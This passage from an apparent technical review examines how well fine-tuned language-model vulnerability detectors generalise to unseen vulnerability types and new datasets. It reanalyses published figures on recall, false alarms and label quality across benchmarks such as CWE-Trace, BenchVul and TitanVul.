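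With Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, the probe scored 79.8% on 169 pairs of seen types and 69.4% on 234 pairs of unseen types. With Llama-3.1 8B, it scored 66.3% on seen types and 66.7% on unseen types. The other three models had gaps of 2 to 10 points between seen and unseen types. These probes are weaker on seen types than one would want from a detector, but most of what they learned carried over to unseen types.

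### When does a general detector beat a specialist?

Steenhoek and colleagues (2022) and Al Atiiq and colleagues (2024) both found that specialists, detectors trained on one vulnerability type, usually beat a general detector on their own type, but the exceptions differ. In the 2022 study, the general detector sometimes did better on input validation and resource errors, and with CodeBERT it beat all five specialists. In the 2024 study, the general detector matched the specialist on input validation but trailed by 11 points of F1 on use after free, a kind of resource error.

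The amount of training data probably explains the CodeBERT result. In another experiment, Steenhoek and colleagues found that CodeBERT needed about 58,000 samples of mostly safe code to perform well, while most of the other detectors needed 10,000 to 20,000. None of the five groups had more than 37,291 samples, so only the combined version had enough.

The breadth of the types also matters. The 2022 resource-error group covers memory, files and other resources, so a detector specialized in it is already fairly general. Al Atiiq and colleagues' specialist learned a single, well-defined flaw, and it trained on balanced data with unrelated safe code, which made false alarms easier to avoid. Neither study compared detectors at a fixed false-positive rate. Small differences in F1 also mean little. When Steenhoek and colleagues retrained detectors on Devign with different random seeds, F1 typically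 varied by about 3 points, far more than the half-point difference on input validation in the 2024 study.

On the full mix of types, the best specialist had a recall of only 48%, compared with 77% for the 2024 general classifier, and raised slightly more false alarms. A mixture-of-experts detector combines several specialists with a router that chooses between them. But covering an unseen type means training a new specialist and retraining the router, according to *One-for-All Does Not Work! Enhancing Vulnerability Detection by Mixture-of-Experts (MoE)* (2025).

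### Detectors that claim to cover many types

Most published detectors train on many types at once. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *It Only Gets Worse*, checked whether seven of them worked across the range that their developers had declared. They rebuilt each detector from its original code and data, then measured accuracy on up to ten types, giving priority to common ones. They counted 90% as a pass:

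| Detector | Types passed | Highest accuracy | Lowest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SySeVR | 2 of 10 | Integer overflow, 93% | Command injection, 38% |
| VulDeeLocator | 3 of 10 | Integer overflow, 95% | Use of a null pointer, 59% |
| DeepWuKong | 3 of 10 | Integer overflow, 95% | Command injection, 63% |
| VulCNN | 2 of 6 | Format strings, 100% | Heap overflow, 60% |
| LineVul | 7 of 10 | Seven types, 100% | Path traversal, 72% |
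| PILOT | 3 of 10 | SQL injection, 91% | Missing authorisation, 0% |
| PDBERT | 4 of 10 | Input validation, 93% | Missing authorisation, 0% |

Only LineVul, PILOT and PDBERT start from a pretrained backbone. The detectors should handle all of these types, so the table shows uneven performance within their declared range, not a failure on unseen types.

The extreme figures are suspicious. To score 0% on a mixture of vulnerable and safe code, a detector would have to get every sample wrong, including the safe ones. The test probably had only a handful of samples, which could also explain LineVul's seven perfect scores. The researchers gave no sample sizes for individual types.

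Vulnerabilities of the same type can also vary a lot in how hard they are to detect. In one experiment, 100 vulnerable and 100 safe functions from real projects were rewritten to remove calls to external functions. LineVul's recall rose from 2% to 37%, and its false-positive rate rose from about 1% to 9%. A detector could therefore do poorly on a held-out type largely because its flaws involve more external calls, rather than because the type was missing from the training data.

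Results on vulnerable–patched pairs are also uneven. In *From Lab to Reality* (2025), a version of LineVul got 10.5% of the out-of-bounds write pairs right, and a version of ReVeal, an older detector, got 14.3%. Several other versions got no pairs right in any of the five most common types. Results depended on the training dataset as well as the type, and some types had few pairs.

Training on many types can work better than this. Lassoued and colleagues trained their small C detector on all 25 types in their test, and it scored an F1 of 100% on out-of-bounds writes and 90.9% on SQL injection, though the test included only six vulnerable programs for each.

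### Do rare types fail because they are rare?

*LLMxCPG* (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025) gives the number of training examples and the results for each vulnerability type. The system uses two fine-tuned models with 32 billion parameters each. The first writes search queries that pick out the lines relevant to a possible flaw, and the second classifies those lines as vulnerable or safe. The training data came from PrimeVul and FormAI, a collection of C programs written by language models. The tests also used real code from two other datasets, SVEN and ReposVul.

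| Type | Vulnerable training samples | Recall, PrimeVul and FormAI | Recall, all four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer errors (CWE-119) | 1,913 | 94% | 61% |
| Use after free (CWE-416) | 1,675 | 74% | 56% |
| Integer overflow (CWE-190) | 1,638 | 75% | 69% |
| Double free (CWE-415) | 1,548 | 82% | 72% |
| Out-of-bounds read (CWE-125) | 391 | not given | 38% |
| Unchecked buffer copy (CWE-120) | 35 | not given | 11% |

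Lekssays and colleagues attribute the low recall in the last two rows mainly to a shortage of training examples. That is plausible, but the detector may have done worse on the two rare types because all their test samples were real code. The four common types had FormAI programs in both the training and test data, while the rare types had none in either. The 11% is also doubtful, because the researchers list only four vulnerable test samples of that type, and recall on four samples can only be a multiple of 25%.

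The 38% recall for out-of-bounds reads conflicts with their other results. On SVEN, the detector missed only about 12 of 259 flaws. Since 122 of the 259 were out-of-bounds reads, it must have caught at least 110 of those. But 38% recall on the 144 out-of-bounds reads in all four datasets would mean it caught only 54.

On SVEN, the detector caught 95% of flaws but also flagged about 75% of the safe samples. The researchers set a separate decision threshold for each dataset, using 20 labelled samples, and the threshold for SVEN was 0.334. On PrimeVul, where it was 0.594, the detector caught 45% of flaws with no false alarms.

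In SVEN, the researchers also counted 44 out-of-bounds writes, a type absent from the training data. They gave no separate score for this type, but the detector missed only 12 vulnerabilities in the whole dataset, so it must have flagged at least 32 of the 44. That minimum doesn't show that the detector transfers to an unseen type, because flagging 75% of all code at random would catch about 33.

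## Does fine-tuning teach vulnerability types, or change how readily the model says "vulnerable"?

In two 2026 studies, one on Linux kernel code and the other on Java and Python programs, fine-tuning mostly changed how much code the models flagged. Both studies measured false alarms as well as recall. Recall alone can't show whether a fine-tuned detector has learned something about flaws in general, because a detector that flags more code of every kind, including safe code, can also catch more flaws of an unseen type than its backbone did.

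### Fifteen tuned models on kernel code

Zibaeirad and Vieira's benchmark, CWE-Trace, contains 834 samples from 417 CVEs in the Linux kernel, with a vulnerable and a patched version for each CVE. Two reviewers checked 1,020 raw samples by hand and discarded changes unrelated to security, code that lacked the context needed to expose the flaw, and vulnerability types with only one example. The remaining samples cover 74 types, and those from 2025 form a separate test set.

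The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 (4 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 billion) and DeepSeek-R1 (32 billion) separately on PrimeVul, MegaVul, the LineVul dataset, Devign and VDISC, which gave 15 tuned models. Training covered yes-or-no detection, detection with a hint about the vulnerability type, and ranking candidate types. Devign has no type labels, so models tuned on it were trained only on yes-or-no detection.

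Neither these fine-tuned models nor the eight untuned models in the same test could reliably tell vulnerable code from patched code. Guessing would score 50%. The best tuned model scored 50.4%, and the best untuned model, CodeLlama, scored 52.1%. The backbones date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current models.

### No extra gain on familiar types

On the 2025 samples, fine-tuning raised Qwen's accuracy almost as much on vulnerability types outside the training labels as on types inside them, and lowered Llama's and DeepSeek's accuracy on both. If fine-tuning had taught the models particular types, accuracy should have risen most on the types in the labels.

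Fine-tuning taught Qwen to give verdicts, but those verdicts were about as accurate as random guessing. Its overall accuracy rose from 11.9% before tuning to between 40.2% and 50.4% afterwards. However, the untuned model gave a verdict on only 37% of the older samples, and missing verdicts count as errors. Dividing each tuned version's accuracy on the older code by the share of samples it answered gives between 50% and 52% for all five.

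Even having the same CVE in the training data didn't consistently help. About 60% of the older CVEs appear in at least one of the training datasets. After training on the LineVul dataset, Qwen gained 33.2 points on CVEs that were in its training data and 36.0 points on the others. One reason may be that a security fix often changes several functions, so the training data can include a CVE without including the function that contains the flaw. Roughly 30% of the overlapping training samples also had the wrong type label.

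This flat result doesn't show that knowledge of one type carries over to the rest, because a gap between seen and unseen types can appear only if the detector works on the seen ones. When Zibaeirad and Vieira ran a balanced check on data like the training data, accuracy stayed near chance even on the training samples. CWE-Trace therefore shows that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to teach any type at all. By contrast, the use-after-free specialist that Al Atiiq and colleagues trained in 2024 caught 84% of the flaws of its own type, so its detection rate had room to fall on other types.

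### Naming the exact type

VDISC labels only five vulnerability types. On the ranking task, by contrast, models trained on it got better at naming those five. After tuning, Qwen and DeepSeek ranked the exact type first 33.3 percentage points more often, and Llama 26.7 points more often. On all other types, the tuned models did no better or slightly worse.

That looks like specialisation, but the evidence comes from only 15 samples of the older code. A gain of 33.3 points is five more correct answers, and a gain of 26.7 points is four. Even if the untuned models had named none of the 15 correctly, five correct answers would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 58%. All three backbones improved, but they were tested on the same 15 samples.

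A model could also get this result without recognising any flaw. Training on VDISC rewards a model for answering with one of five labels. A model that learned only those labels and picked one at random would get about three of the 15 samples right and would never be right about any other type. It could do better by favouring the most common label.

Zibaeirad and Vieira describe the wrong answers with a measure called Hierarchical Distance and Direction (HDD), which combines their count of steps on the CWE tree with a direction. If the true type is an out-of-bounds read (CWE-125), CWE-119 is too general, CWE-126 is too specific, and CWE-787, at the same level, is a "lateral" error. After training on VDISC, the models gave more exact answers, but their wrong answers were less often related to the true type.

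On the 2025 code, only 4.2% of the untuned models' answers were exact, and 86.5% were lateral errors. Many of the answers must have been well outside the right family, because siblings are two steps apart and the average distance was 4.95 steps for Llama and 6.22 for Qwen3-Coder, a larger model built for code. The researchers nonetheless describe the lateral errors as picking the wrong sibling.

Naming only the broad pillar was easier. The best untuned model, StarCoder2, got 61.0% of the pillars right on the 2025 code, but 60.2% of those flaws belong to a single pillar, so always naming that pillar would have scored almost as well. Fine-tuning could also remove an ability the model already had. Llama's score on this task fell by 49 points after it was trained on Devign's yes-or-no labels.

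### Does the backbone or the training data set the direction?

The Directional Failure Index (DFI), the accuracy on vulnerable code minus the accuracy on safe code, shows which way each model errs. Zibaeirad and Vieira average each accuracy over the tests with and without a hint. Without a hint, Llama tuned on PrimeVul caught 1.0% of the vulnerable samples and correctly passed 97.8% of the patched ones. With a hint, the figures were 2.5% and 90.4%. The same backbone tuned on VDISC did the opposite:

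```
Llama tuned on PrimeVul:
  (1.0 + 2.5)/2 − (97.8 + 90.4)/2  =   1.75 − 94.10  ≈  −92.4

Llama tuned on VDISC:
  (90.4 + 94.9)/2 − (7.3 + 5.4)/2  =  92.65 −  6.35  =  +86.3
```

The two Llama models, trained on different datasets, were equally bad at telling vulnerable code from safe code. One missed nearly every flaw and the other flagged nearly everything, but without a hint, recall minus the false-positive rate was within about two points of zero for both. Changing the training dataset had changed little besides how readily Llama answered "vulnerable".

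Here are the DFI values for all 15 tuned models on the older code:

| Training data | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek-R1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | −26.9 | −41.4 | not given |
| PrimeVul | −68.3 | −92.4 | −86.3 |
| LineVul dataset | −52.9 | −88.1 | −98.6 |
| MegaVul | −25.2 | −53.2 | −38.9 |
| Devign | −90.9 | −3.7 | −43.5 |
| VDISC | −38.7 | +86.3 | −31.5 |

(Llama's −3.7 after Devign is not a sign of balance. That model gave a verdict on only 4% of the samples.)

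Zibaeirad and Vieira conclude that each backbone has a stable bias that dominates fine-tuning. The tuned models' biases were stable over time, since each model's DFI kept the same sign on the 2025 code. But the backbone's dominance doesn't fit the Llama column, where changing the dataset moved the DFI by 179 points. Averaged over the three backbones, the DFI runs from −82 for PrimeVul to +5 for VDISC. Averaged over the five datasets, it runs only from −60 for DeepSeek to −30 for Llama. The training data therefore mattered at least as much as the backbone, but neither alone determines the direction of the bias, because training on VDISC caused mass false alarms only in Llama.

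The DeepSeek results can't support the claim either. According to the paper, fine-tuning often amplified DeepSeek's tendency to flag everything. Taken at face value, the figures show a complete reversal, from a DFI of +94.8 for the untuned DeepSeek-R1 to negative values for all five tuned versions on both the older and the newer code. But the untuned model has 7 billion parameters and the tuned ones have 32 billion. The paper's reported accuracy loss from tuning, 0.6 to 29.1 points, mixes the same two sizes. It equals the smaller model's 50.0% minus the tuned models' scores on the older code. Without a test of the untuned 32-billion-parameter model, we can't separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

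A backbone's bias can also depend on the prompt. Without a hint, untuned Mistral flagged 88% of the vulnerable samples and 90% of the patched ones. When the prompt named a vulnerability type to check for, it flagged 20% and 26%, respectively. These opposite biases average to a DFI of +11.9, which looks fairly balanced.

### From C to Java

The other 2026 study also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The untuned model flagged 99.4% of the safe Java programs in that study as vulnerable, although it had leaned towards "safe" on kernel code, so its bias isn't a fixed property of the backbone.

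In that study, Chen and colleagues trained models on C and C++ code from Juliet and tested them on Java, with five of the eleven vulnerability types absent from the training data. The overall results for Qwen3-8B show what happened as training increased:

| Training | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.653 |
| About 3,100 samples | 0.948 | 0.866 | 0.688 |
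| About 70,700 samples, one pass | 0.960 | 0.955 | 0.673 |
| About 70,700 samples, two passes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 |

Recall rose with more training, but so did false alarms, until the model flagged every program. F1 barely changed. Fine-tuning on the small training set also left 93.1% of the untuned model's false alarms in place.

F1 scores for individual types seem to show strong transfer. With the small training set, F1 rose most on two types that were absent from training, by 0.575 on insecure cookies (CWE-614) and by 0.413 on trust-boundary violations (CWE-501). The largest gain on a type that was in the training set was 0.134.

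But false alarms also rose sharply on these two types. On trust-boundary violations, for example, fine-tuning raised the number of flaws the model flagged from 21 to 77 of 83, and the number of safe programs it flagged from 11 to 38 of 43. Flagging every program would have given an F1 of 0.699 on cookies and 0.794 on trust boundaries. The tuned model did slightly better than that on cookies (0.729) and slightly worse on trust boundaries (0.778).

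These two types gained most because the untuned model had rarely flagged them. SQL injection was also absent from the training data, but its F1 rose by only 0.012 because the untuned model already flagged 99% of the safe programs for that type and could hardly flag more. Chen and colleagues conclude that training had lowered the model's general threshold for answering "vulnerable", since the training data had no examples that could teach it about cookies or trust boundaries.

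### The syntax-tree check

Chen and colleagues then tried to find out what was causing the false alarms. They took the model trained on the small set of ordinary source code and, without retraining it, gave it the Java programs as syntax trees. A syntax tree breaks a program into nested parts, such as a function call and its arguments. It keeps the names from the code, but the text around them looks very different.

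The false-positive rate fell from 0.866 to 0.583. The model no longer raised 427 of the original 1,147 false alarms but raised 53 new ones, a net reduction of 374. Recall also fell, from 0.948 to 0.723, so the model missed about 319 more flaws, or about six for every seven fewer false alarms.

The tree format alone doesn't make a model flag fewer programs. The untuned Qwen3-8B flagged 99.9% of the safe programs when they were given as trees, and a version trained on trees flagged 99.5%. The rate dropped only when a model trained on one format was tested on the other. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that training on text had taught the model to rely on surface features of C code, such as function names and syntax patterns, and that the tree format disrupted this.

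A simpler explanation could account for much of the result. An unfamiliar format might just make a tuned model less ready to answer "vulnerable", which would lower both recall and false alarms, as happened here. The ability to tell flawed code from safe code improved somewhat, with recall minus the false-positive rate rising from 0.08 to 0.14, but both values are poor. False alarms fell on all five types absent from the training data and on five of the six present in it, so the drop didn't depend on whether a type was in the training data.

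The pattern was similar on 1,108 Python programs. Fine-tuning raised the false-positive rate from 0.703 to 0.858. Switching to trees lowered it to 0.554, but also lowered recall from 0.976 to 0.698. The clearest case was weak random-number generation (CWE-330). The untuned model flagged 5% of the safe programs, the tuned model flagged 56%, and the tuned model reading trees flagged 5%. That type was in the training data, but with only six samples.

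Chen and colleagues suggest using the check as a filter that passes on an alarm only if the model flags both the text and the tree. On the Java test, the filter would still flag 54% of the safe programs, and recall would be at most 0.723. The filter might suit a team that loses a lot of time or money to each false alarm, but it doesn't make the model a good detector.

### Missed flaws or false alarms?

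Fine-tuned detectors can fail badly by calling too much code safe or too much code vulnerable. Llama fine-tuned on PrimeVul missed 99% of the flaws in kernel code when it had no hint, while Qwen3-8B fine-tuned on the larger Juliet set flagged every Java program as vulnerable. Several features of the training data might make a detector more prone to one error or the other.

The most obvious influence on how readily a model says "vulnerable" is the share of vulnerable code in its training data. If 97% of the training samples are safe, a model can get a low average loss by favouring "safe". On a merged dataset with corrected labels and about 97% safe code, the best detector in *VulValidate* (2026) found only 39.7% of the vulnerable functions. Its precision and accuracy imply a false-positive rate of about 1.5%.

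Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) came closest to a controlled test in *Investigating Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection*. They drew sets of 25,000 samples from VDISC and DiverseVul and raised the vulnerable share from 10% to 50% in steps. With both CodeBERT and Llama 3.1, recall clearly improved once the share reached 30%. F1 improved too, but recall is the better evidence because F1 can rise just from having more vulnerable samples in the test set. The experiment didn't separate vulnerability types seen in training from unseen ones.

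Other results show that class share alone can't explain how often a model misses flaws. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection*, fine-tuned CodeBERT and a related encoder, GraphCodeBERT, on nine sets of C functions. One set, from the Asterisk project, had 56 vulnerable functions and 17,070 safe ones. CodeBERT missed five of the nine flaws in its test portion and raised almost no false alarms, as class share would lead us to expect. But CodeBERT's highest miss rate, 68%, came on a version of Devign with 46% vulnerable functions. On the same data, GraphCodeBERT missed 42% of the flaws and raised two and a half times as many false alarms as CodeBERT.

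Guo and colleagues also describe a vulnerability type that was absent from training and that CodeBERT always missed, even after several attempts to correct for the imbalance. But the test set had only five flaws and the detector caught three of them, so at most two were of the missed type.

CWE-Trace used training data that was much closer to balanced than the original datasets. Zibaeirad and Vieira repeated the vulnerable samples 15 to 20 times in PrimeVul, MegaVul and VDISC, and twice in Devign. By their figures, about 63% of the Devign training samples would then be vulnerable, yet Qwen still had a DFI of −90.9 after training on them.

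The choice of safe training code may matter as much as the amount. *Cyber-JEV* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) started with 197 vulnerable and 5,026 safe functions from standard datasets, then added 3,357 vulnerable functions, but no safe ones, from archives of security fixes. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters, trained on this mixture, was tested on 1,924 safe functions from the archives' source files that it had not seen in training. It flagged 94.0% of them as vulnerable. The model had apparently learned to treat code resembling the archives as vulnerable.

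Adding the patched versions of the vulnerable functions lowered the figure only to 89.9%. It fell to 41.5% when Zhao and colleagues also added unchanged functions from the same files and trained the model to rank each vulnerable function above its safe counterparts. This second step changed both the data and the training objective, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The test also used new safe code from a familiar source, not a new vulnerability type.

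Similarity to vulnerable training code can cause false alarms even when the classes are balanced. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, trained detectors only on vulnerable–patched pairs, which kept the classes balanced. They then ranked patched test samples by how close they were to vulnerable training code in the model's internal representation. The false-positive rate was 9.4% in the tenth ranked lowest-risk and 58.8% in the tenth ranked highest-risk. If this also holds for unseen types, detectors would raise false alarms on types whose code resembles vulnerable training code and miss flaws in more distant types. This is a guess, because none of the test groups was an unseen type.

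Function length could have a similar effect. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) reports that longer functions in PrimeVul are more often vulnerable, and that a CodeBERT detector scores longer functions higher even when the relevant content stays the same. Such a detector would tend to raise false alarms on a type that usually occurs in long functions and to miss flaws in short functions.

Whether the training answers include written reasoning may also matter. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) reports that models trained without written reasoning raised large numbers of false alarms on patched code, while models trained with it missed more flaws.

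The source of the labels may also affect how readily a model says "vulnerable". According to Jiang and colleagues, VDISC's labels come from three static-analysis tools. Such tools often flag patterns that also occur in safe code. In CWE-Trace, every backbone had its highest recall on the older code, without a hint, after training on VDISC: 45% for Qwen, 90% for Llama and 48% for DeepSeek. But VDISC is also by far the largest of the five datasets and labels only five vulnerability types, so its labelling method may not be the reason.

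No study here varied one of these features at a time while holding out a vulnerability type, so we don't know which of them determines whether a detector misses an unseen type or raises many false alarms. The outcome is also hard to predict. PrimeVul and VDISC both consist mostly of safe C and C++ functions, and Zibaeirad and Vieira repeated the vulnerable samples in both by a similar factor. They also used the same training tasks, yet Llama ended up at opposite extremes on the two datasets.

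## Is the drop caused by new types or by new data?

Tests on new vulnerability types often also use a different dataset, different projects and a different labelling method. The specialist detectors that Al Atiiq and colleagues trained lost much of their recall on other types even within one pool of data, so new types can cause a drop by themselves. But detectors also do much worse on a new dataset when the types are familiar, and the change of dataset probably accounts for most of the drop in several cross-dataset comparisons.

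Some datasets are also harder than others. *VulnBench* (Norton, Eyers and Liesaputra, 2026) compared five code models on eight datasets, mostly in C and C++, and found wide differences in F1. Choosing a better decision threshold raised F1 by up to 54%. A lower score on a second dataset therefore doesn't prove that a detector learned something specific to the first.

### Wrong labels and copied code

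Most large datasets automatically label every function changed by a security fix as vulnerable. But a fix often changes other functions too, for example to update how they call the repaired one. In 2024, Ding and colleagues manually checked 50 functions labeled vulnerable in Devign and found that only 24% were. The sample was small, so the true share could be anywhere from 14% to 37%. They also cite an earlier check that found 25% of these labels were correct in BigVul and 60% in DiverseVul.

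For PrimeVul, they used two stricter rules. A function counts as vulnerable if it is the only one that the fix changed, or if the description in the National Vulnerability Database points to it. Their checks found 86% of the labels from the first rule correct and 92% from the second. Besides removing copies and splitting the data by date, they kept functions from the same fix together. StarCoder2 did far worse on PrimeVul than on BigVul:

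| Trained on | Tested on | F1 | Recall on pairs | False-positive rate on patched code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3% | 77% | 44% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1% | 2% | 1% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1% | 10% | 9% |

In both the first and third rows, the training and test data come from the same dataset, yet F1 differs by 50 points between the two rows, so that part of the drop does not come from moving a detector to unfamiliar data. Training on BigVul instead of PrimeVul lowered F1 by the other 15 points. New types are unlikely to explain much of either part, because the two datasets overlap and share their most common types.

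The exact copies in BigVul's test set explain little of the 50-point drop. Even if StarCoder2 caught all of them, leaving them out would lower its recall by only about four points. Vulnerable code is also rarer in PrimeVul, which lowers F1 even if the detector performs the same. With its BigVul recall and false-positive rate, a detector would have an F1 of roughly 56% on PrimeVul. The rest of the drop probably comes from the corrected labels, the split by date and the separation of functions from the same fix. Ding and colleagues changed all of these at once, so it isn't known how much each contributed.

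Wrong labels can raise a score as well as lower it. If the same faulty rule was used to label the training and test data, a detector can score well by predicting which functions a fix is likely to change.

### A detector that scored 97% on its own data

Another result from 2024, also on models that are now outdated, is even more lopsided. Guo, Patsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Outside the Comfort Zone*, put together 13,532 C functions, half of them vulnerable. They fine-tuned three models on 80% of these, then tested them on the remaining 20% and on five other datasets. Two of the models were CodeLlama, with 7 billion parameters, and the much smaller CodeBERT:

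| Test data | CodeLlama, recall | CodeLlama, FPR | CodeBERT, recall | CodeBERT, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own dataset | 96% | 2% | 75% | 32% |
| LineVul dataset | 95% | 89% | 63% | 31% |
| PrimeVul | 95% | 91% | 86% | 42% |
| Devign | 97% | 96% | 63% | 57% |
| Lin2017 | 100% | 99% | 95% | 37% |
| Choi2017 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 98% |

CodeLlama's F1 was 97% on the dataset it was trained on, but on the other five it flagged almost everything as vulnerable. If it had failed to recognise new types, it would have missed many flaws, but it missed very few. Instead, it wrongly flagged safe code. Neither model could tell vulnerable code from safe code in Choi2017, a dataset from a study of buffer overruns, which are among the most familiar flaws in C.

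The drop may be due to how Guo and colleagues built their dataset. They collected the vulnerable functions from GitHub projects with known CVEs but took the safe ones from DiverseVul. CodeLlama may have learned to tell the two sources apart, which wouldn't help on a dataset where vulnerable and safe functions come from the same source.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning helps only in the settings a model was trained for. This conclusion fits CodeLlama better than CodeBERT. CodeBERT scored much lower than CodeLlama on the original data but still separated vulnerable from safe code on three of the other five datasets. Overlap between datasets could explain some of this result, since DiverseVul is one of PrimeVul's sources.

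### Eight training sets and one test set

A fairer comparison keeps the test code fixed and changes only the training data, so a harder test can't explain differences in the results. Li and colleagues did this in July 2025 with a new test set, BenchVul.

They merged seven public datasets into 304,726 pairs of code from before and after a fix. Removing repeated pairs and pairs whose two versions were identical left about 101,000. Nearly all the pairs with identical versions came from BigVul, and most were probably safe functions that the fixes never touched. A language model filtered out changes unrelated to security, and the first author reviewed the remaining candidates by hand.

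Li and colleagues aimed to have 50 vulnerable functions, each with its fix, for every type on MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. Where there were too few real examples, language-model agents invented an application and an attack, wrote vulnerable code, fixed it and reviewed the fix. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote these examples and GPT-4o checked them. Seven researchers then judged a sample of 275 pairs from the whole benchmark and found 253 (92%) correct. In the revised paper, presented at a software engineering conference in April 2026, Li and colleagues reduced the 25 types to 21 because some overlapped.

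They built a training set, TitanVul, from the same merged data. One agent judged whether each change fixed a vulnerability, a second criticised that judgement, and a third gave a final score. Removing functions that were also in BenchVul left 38,863 vulnerable functions with their fixes (38,548 in the revised version). A manual audit rated 94% of the pairs valid.

Li and colleagues then trained six models on each of eight datasets: the seven originals and TitanVul. All six models date from 2024 or earlier. These are the accuracies for UniXcoder, generally the strongest of them, where guessing would give 50%:

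| Training data | Vulnerable labels judged correct | Its own test set | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 25% | 77.6% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| VulnPatchPairs | 36% | 59.5% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| CVEfixes | 52% | 71.3% | 60.7% | 62.1% |
| DiverseVul | 60% | 58.8% | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| PrimeVul | 86% | 54.9% | 64% | 70.6% |
| CleanVul | 91% | 66.5% | 69.5% | 67.4% |
| SafeCoder | not given | 71.3% | 71.6% | 67.6% |
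| TitanVul | 94% | 58.4% | 76.7% | 73.0% |

The detector trained on BigVul had the best score on its own test set and the worst on BenchVul. The other five models trained on BigVul scored between 51% and 58% on BenchVul. UniXcoder had a recall of 91%, and its accuracy implies a false-positive rate of 87%, so it flagged nearly everything as vulnerable.

In the experiments by Ding and colleagues, UniXcoder trained on BigVul had the opposite problem, catching less than 1% of the flaws in PrimeVul's vulnerable–patched pairs. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues trained on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, while Ding and colleagues kept BigVul's usual mix, which is mostly safe code. Neither version could tell vulnerable code from patched code.

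New types explain little of the 26-point fall. If they were the main cause, a detector trained on BigVul, which consists largely of memory flaws, should have kept its accuracy on out-of-bounds reads and writes. It scored no higher than 61% on any type in BenchVul. Programming language also explains little, because accuracy on the C and C++ samples was only three points higher than on the full benchmark. BigVul was one of BenchVul's sources, so some of BenchVul's projects must also have been in the training data.

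With better training data, differences between types become visible. UniXcoder trained on PrimeVul scored 76% on null-pointer flaws (CWE-476) and 48% on server-side request forgery (CWE-918), in which an attacker makes a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Server-side request forgery is a web flaw that PrimeVul's C and C++ code is unlikely to cover well, so this could be a gap between seen and unseen types. But the programming language probably changed too, which could also explain the difference. Each type has only about 100 functions, so these accuracies could be off by 10 points either way.

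A model could still do poorly on a vulnerability type after training on many examples from the same general family. When trained on TitanVul, UniXcoder scored 93% on SQL injection and command injection (CWE-77) but only 58% on use after free, although memory flaws are common in several of the merged datasets.

### How far can we trust the TitanVul result?

Detectors usually do worse on an independent benchmark than on held-back samples from their own dataset, but those trained on TitanVul did better on BenchVul. UniXcoder rose from 58.4% to 76.7%, and DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B from 58.3% to 78.8%. Li and colleagues attribute this to clean data. When they trained UniXcoder on all the public datasets combined, without the agents' filtering, it scored 64.7% on BenchVul. The combined data came from the same sources as TitanVul, so missing types probably don't explain the 12-point difference.

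But the same team built TitanVul and BenchVul from the same seven datasets, and used language models to select real fixes for both that a reader could understand from a single function. The filtering may therefore have helped partly by making the training data resemble the test data. Removing shared functions doesn't fully solve this, because related functions from the same project could still appear in both the training and test data.

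Two findings suggest that this similarity doesn't fully explain the result. UniXcoder scored 71.6% on BenchVul after training on SafeCoder, a different group's dataset with only about 1,200 pairs. Accuracy also tends to rise with the share of correct labels across the datasets in the table, although those datasets differ in their languages and vulnerability types too.

On C and C++ code alone, TitanVul's lead over PrimeVul shrinks from about 13 points to 2.4. That test has only 230 pairs, so the remaining lead could easily be chance. TitanVul's advantage on the full benchmark may come mostly from covering more languages and the types common in them, rather than from better labels. Some models, including CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, did better after training on PrimeVul. CodeBERT scored 58.3% with PrimeVul and 50.4% with TitanVul.

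The revised paper reports results for real and synthetic test code separately, using a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Trained on BigVul, the model scored 70.3% on BigVul's own test set, 49.3% on BenchVul's real code and 52.4% on its synthetic code. Trained on TitanVul, it scored 59.0% on TitanVul's own test set, 88.1% on the real code and 78.5% on the synthetic code, so the rise doesn't depend on the synthetic samples. But the reported margins imply that the next-best training set reached about 84% on the real code, only about four points behind TitanVul. Testing TitanVul on another team's benchmark would be more convincing.

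Li and colleagues also added 100 synthetic vulnerable functions per type to TitanVul, which raised UniXcoder's accuracy on BenchVul from 76.7% to 87.4%. One of the larger gains was on hard-coded credentials (CWE-798), where a programmer writes a password or key into the code. Accuracy on this type, which had only 21 examples in the merged data, rose from 60% to 83%.

Synthetic test data weakens this evidence that a detector needs examples of each type. Only 21 real examples were available, so at least 29 of the 50 vulnerable test functions must have been synthetic, generated by the same process as the added training data. UniXcoder may have learned the style of that process. But in the revised experiments, adding synthetic data also raised accuracy on real code from 88.1% to 93.2%, so style can't fully explain the improvement.

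### The same ten types in a new dataset

Keeping the vulnerability types fixed is the most direct way to measure the effect of new data. *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this with VulnLens, a detector for C and C++. For each function, GPT-5.4 writes seven short descriptions of what the code does, including its memory access and data flow, without access to the label. A 7-billion-parameter model encodes the code and the descriptions, and added layers combine these encodings to classify the function. Training updates only the added layers.

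The training set had 1,000 functions from PrimeVul, 100 for each of ten types, including buffer errors, use after free and path traversal. The researchers then tested the detector on 526 other PrimeVul functions and, without retraining, on 500 functions of the same ten types from another dataset, SecVulEval. They excluded any function that was also in PrimeVul. They ran two general-purpose models on both test sets for comparison:

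| | Accuracy, PrimeVul | Accuracy, SecVulEval | Recall, PrimeVul | Recall, SecVulEval | FPR, PrimeVul | FPR, SecVulEval |
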